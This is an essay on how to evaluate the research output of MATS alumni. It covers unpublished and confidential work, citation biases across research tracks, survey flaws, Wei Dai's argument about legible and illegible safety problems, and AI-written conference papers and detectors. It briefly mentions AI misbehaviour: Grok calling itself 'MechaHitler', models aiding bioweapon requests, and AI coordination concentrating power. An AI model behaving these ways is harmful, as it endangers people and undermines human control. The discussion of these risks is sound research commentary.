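Research inside AI companies is probably the largest gap in visible output, because so many alumni work there. System cards cover only part of this research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI advertised how its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but left this out of an 81-page system card. Work that a company has less reason to publicize, such as an internal test that led it to delay a release, might never appear anywhere.

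Some researchers withhold findings because they consider them dangerous. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, announced that it would keep most results from its new research private by default. For the next two years, a count of its papers would have captured little of that research. But MIRI reported in 2020 that the new directions had largely failed, so the count would not have missed a major success.

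Policy advice is often confidential too. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey planned to keep working on AI policy in the US government. The best outcome of a year of such work might be a memo that stops a bad rule. Theory is usually public but can have very few readers. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) cited a philosopher who thought certain problems in AI alignment were important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers.

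Negative results and tools do badly when reviewers compare them with exciting new methods. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports that NeurIPS now has reviewers judge the novelty of negative results and infrastructure against other work of the same type. A good tool can also have many users who never cite it. *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), by the editors of Transactions on Machine Learning Research, encourages interpretability researchers to build tools that readers can use, and gives a page on the website Neuronpedia as an example.

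Help given to colleagues is the hardest to trace. Another respondent to the 2024 survey said that researchers they met through MATS had since asked them for things like comments on drafts. Comments that catch an error improve the colleague's paper without adding to the helper's record.

### Where the bias enters

These gaps multiply because work has to pass through several steps before it affects a count. For example, two groups of alumni, one in machine learning and one in policy, might each complete 20 equally good projects.

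| Step | Machine learning | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Projects completed | 20 | 20 |
| Share that alumni write up in public | 75% | 50% |
| Share of those that databases index | 80% | 30% |
| Papers the evaluator finds | 12 | 3 |
| Average citations per paper | 16 | 4 |
| Total citations | 192 | 12 |

The machine learning group has sixteen times as many citations for work of the same quality, because it has four times as many papers and four times as many citations per paper. Adjusting citations for the field removes the difference in citations per paper but not the difference in the number of papers.

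Early citation counts also favour familiar kinds of research. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) studied articles from 2001 across all scientific fields. It counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more weight for journals that had little in common. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%, but less likely to be highly cited in their first few years. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, and their citation counts varied more.

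A 24-month window would probably undervalue some of a programme's most original work, which is a reason to have experts read unusual papers early. But neglect doesn't show that a paper is good, and judging novelty by the mix of sources a paper cites is crude. This method can rate a muddled paper as highly novel because it cites both philosophers and engineers, and it misses a surprising proof that cites only the usual journals.

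### Five tracks and one survey

Applicants to MATS's cohort 10.0 could choose from five research tracks, and excellent work in each would show up in different places.

| Track | An excellent result might be | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | A test that exposes a flaw in current models | Preprints and conference papers |
| Policy & Strategy | Advice that changes a draft law | Perhaps a report, perhaps only a private memo |
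| Technical Governance | A way to verify how much computing power a developer used | Reports and some papers |
| Theory | A proof that a popular approach can't work | A paper or forum post with few citations |
| Compute Infrastructure | Software that halves the cost of experiments | A code repository |

Comparisons between MATS cohorts can mislead if the mix of tracks changes, because MATS's publication figures for each cohort combine all tracks. Suppose empirical fellows average 20 citations and everyone else averages 4. A cohort that is 90% empirical would then average 18.4 citations, and one that is 70% empirical would average 15.2. That is a 17% drop, even though the average within each group hasn't changed.

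A survey could reach work that databases miss, but only if people reply. For cohorts 5 to 8, 96 people answered MATS's 2025 survey, about a third of the 295 listed in the publication tracker.

The survey's bias towards successful alumni is hard to detect in its publication figures. In cohorts 6 and 7, 39 of 53 respondents (74%) reported a publication, and the tracker shows one for 113 of 148 people (76%). But the tracker data are from May 2026, so alumni had more time to publish. MATS also treated missing answers as "no", which lowers the survey's figures, while successful alumni were more eager to respond, which probably raises them. These opposite errors could have made the two percentages similar by accident.

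The survey's employment figures look wrong. By MATS's percentages, about 101 of the 106 respondents it analysed belonged to an AI safety organisation and about 86 to a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. At least 81 people must appear in both columns, though MATS describes the data as current employers. All 18 respondents from phase 8.1 appear under frontier labs, yet their cohort's main phase took place the same summer MATS sent the survey. Some answers may record a different kind of affiliation, or they may have been coded incorrectly.

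MATS would have found little hidden work even if every alum had responded, because the outcomes it analysed were publications, conference papers, funding and type of employer. In 2024, MATS had also asked alumni about other impactful outcomes, and 20% of respondents described one. One had organised two conferences on alignment and singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. Another had interested more people at their university in alignment, and their adviser was about to offer a course on AI safety. Asking specifically about tools, advice and unpublished research would probably uncover more, since people often forget to mention them when a question is open-ended.

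### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, makes a more radical criticism of visible research. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI, or allow others to, until the problem is solved. They may overlook or fail to understand an illegible problem, so they may allow deployment before it is solved.

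Suppose the legible problems will take six years to solve, the illegible ones will take eight, and developers will release a very powerful AI as soon as they have solved the legible ones. If more researchers join the work on legible problems and finish in four years, the release comes two years earlier, which leaves four years instead of six to work on the illegible problems. Dai concludes that, for reducing existential risk, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because decision-makers would then wait for a solution.

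The most common reply was that leaders might not wait for the legible problems to be solved. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If developers in the example would release their AI after five years regardless, solving the legible problems in four years would be a clear gain. Dai answered that the argument still applies to any problems that do delay a release, such as a model that helps people build biological weapons on request.

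Another commenter suggested that more legible problems may also be more important, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to fruitless ones. This commenter also asked for concrete examples, and Dai later listed some in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. They include the risk that AI systems' ability to coordinate will concentrate power, and the need for AI to be competent at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. Dai also acknowledged an older counterargument from Paul Christiano, that solving a legible problem can build the knowledge needed for a less legible one. Others thought the idea was not new, and one traced it to a 2023 talk in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris explained how he chooses problems that AI companies are not yet working on.

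Mistakes in either direction could do harm. One reader said the post made them care slightly less about preventing the use of AI for weapons of mass destruction, which would be a bad result if Dai is wrong.

Dai's argument is a reason to judge which problem a paper addresses, but not a reason to prefer unpublished work. A legible problem is different from legible output, and a widely read paper may be the best way to make an illegible problem legible. The argument also makes expert review harder, because two specialists who agree that a paper is sound could give it opposite scores for usefulness. A panel should include people on both sides of this dispute and report their usefulness scores separately.

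### Polished work of little value

Counts can also include work that looks like research but contributes almost nothing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted to three archives between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI-assisted writing, they compared the words in abstracts from before 2023 with the words in versions of those abstracts rewritten by a language model. They treated each author's first flagged paper as the start of AI use, then compared how the author's output changed after that point with the change among similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

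Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names, which suggests that AI helped people who are slow to write in English. So some of the extra papers may be good research that would otherwise have appeared later.

Writing quality became a worse guide to research quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

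Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. A busy period could also explain it, because a researcher who writes more papers gives the detector more chances to flag one. They also left core AI fields out of the productivity analysis, and their data end before more capable reasoning models arrived. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), based on about 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025, is more sceptical about how deeply AI has changed research. But working faster is enough to raise paper counts. If a programme's alumni took up AI and their output rose by the arXiv figure, 50 papers would become 68, even if they had no more good ideas than before.

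Kirgis and colleagues tested how much of the research AI could do by itself. They gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting changes in the data given to a model. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

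The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and spent less than half of their model budgets. They also kept rejecting the drafts in their own reviews, but mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

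Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. A second model made similar mistakes on one of the questions, but newer models may not. If the pattern holds for now, a finished paper with working code is weaker evidence of an alumnus's ability than it was a few years ago. Choosing the question and recognising a dead end are better evidence of that ability.

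### AI-written papers at conferences

Machine learning venues are already receiving many more papers. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) relays reports that submissions in one ACL review cycle rose from about 10,000 to over 17,000, and says that TMLR now receives 500 submissions every 19 days instead of about every 60 days.

The best evidence about AI's share of the writing comes from the chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track. Position papers argue for a point of view, and NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write them substantially themselves. The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags those that look AI-written.

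| NeurIPS track | Year | At least half of passages flagged | At least 90% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers | 2025 | 28.5% of papers | 11.9% |
| Position papers | 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% |
| Datasets and evaluations | 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Datasets and evaluations | 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% |

The detector flagged none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference that preceded the release of ChatGPT. The result depends heavily on passage length. Using passages of about 100 words reduced the share of 2026 position papers with at least 90% flagged from 42.7% to 12.7%. The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review and requested evidence that another 123 had complied with the policy.

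AI-text detectors are least reliable when people and AI write together. Saha, Juneja and colleagues tested five detectors on peer reviews with different mixtures of human and AI writing, and all five misclassified some reviews (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 2026). A high score also isn't direct evidence of whether a paper's experiments are sound. An evaluator could use a detector to decide which papers to examine first, but shouldn't deduct points for a high score.

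Conference reviewers filter out some weak work. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) reports that papers NeurIPS and ICLR did not accept have higher average AI-detection scores than accepted ones, and that their scores have risen faster. Weak work should therefore inflate counts of accepted papers less than counts of preprints. But GPTZero, which sells a tool for checking references, found invented citations in 51 of 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Authors can also improve their odds by submitting more papers. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits five has about a 41% chance of at least one acceptance. An evaluator needs to know how many papers alumni submitted as well as how many were accepted.

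Some authors submit the same work more than once. In *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026), the organisers of a large AI conference estimate that it probably received thousands of dual submissions, either within the conference or between it and other venues. Evaluators therefore also have to remove these duplicates from their counts.

A person may be listed as an author without understanding the paper. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists ICLR 2027 submissions and preprints whose own text describes some results as placeholders or leaves them blank. Shah cautions that this doesn't establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to deceive. As an editor of TMLR, he also invited authors to discuss ten papers headed for rejection. According to *AI代写论文露馅？* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, he met with authors about seven of the papers, and for three, the authors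 could not answer basic questions such as what a symbol meant. Because Shah chose papers already in trouble, these numbers don't describe ordinary submissions, but they do show that contribution statements now need to include what the AI did.

### Four remedies

Indexing forum posts and reports would stop evaluators from ignoring research just because of where it appeared, which would help theorists and policy researchers most. But most forum posts have had no formal review, AI makes them even easier to produce than papers, and a wider index would contain more duplicates. Evaluators should therefore use the index to find work for experts to read, not to produce a bigger count.

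**Comparing people within tracks** removes most of the advantage of large, fast-publishing fields, but it makes the samples much smaller. If MATS divided 120 fellows evenly among five tracks, each would have 24, too few to detect any but very large differences after a year or two. Some fellows also fit several tracks, so evaluators should assign tracks, like fields, before they see any citations. They can't use these comparisons to decide whether theory deserves more money than policy, because each track has its own scale.

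**Confidential references** can cover company research, withheld findings, private advice and help to colleagues. But they bring back the problem of trusting insiders and favour alumni with senior friends. A useful reference would describe what the person did, what changed because of it and who else could confirm this, not just praise them. The evaluator could ask for a second referee who didn't choose or manage the alumnus, and report confidential evidence separately from public evidence. For dangerous findings, the alumnus could leave a dated description with a trusted third party and release it once secrecy is no longer necessary. Others could then check whether the referees had exaggerated, even if years later.

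Asking each alumnus to choose a few works removes the reward for volume and lets people submit a tool or a report instead of a paper. If three reviewers each spent three hours on every work, reviewing three works from each of the 87 people in MATS's publication data for 9.0 would take about 2,350 hours, and reviewing one from each would take about 780. But people with more attempts would still have an advantage. If the quality of someone's work follows a bell curve, the best of three attempts will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above their mean, and the best of ten will be 1.54 above it. Alumni should therefore say how many works they chose from.

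A short interview about a chosen work could also show whether the alumnus understands it. TMLR plans to start using an automated system in January 2027 to interview some authors before sending their papers to reviewers. Interviews would favour confident speakers and people fluent in English, so an alumnus who struggles should be able to answer in writing under supervision.
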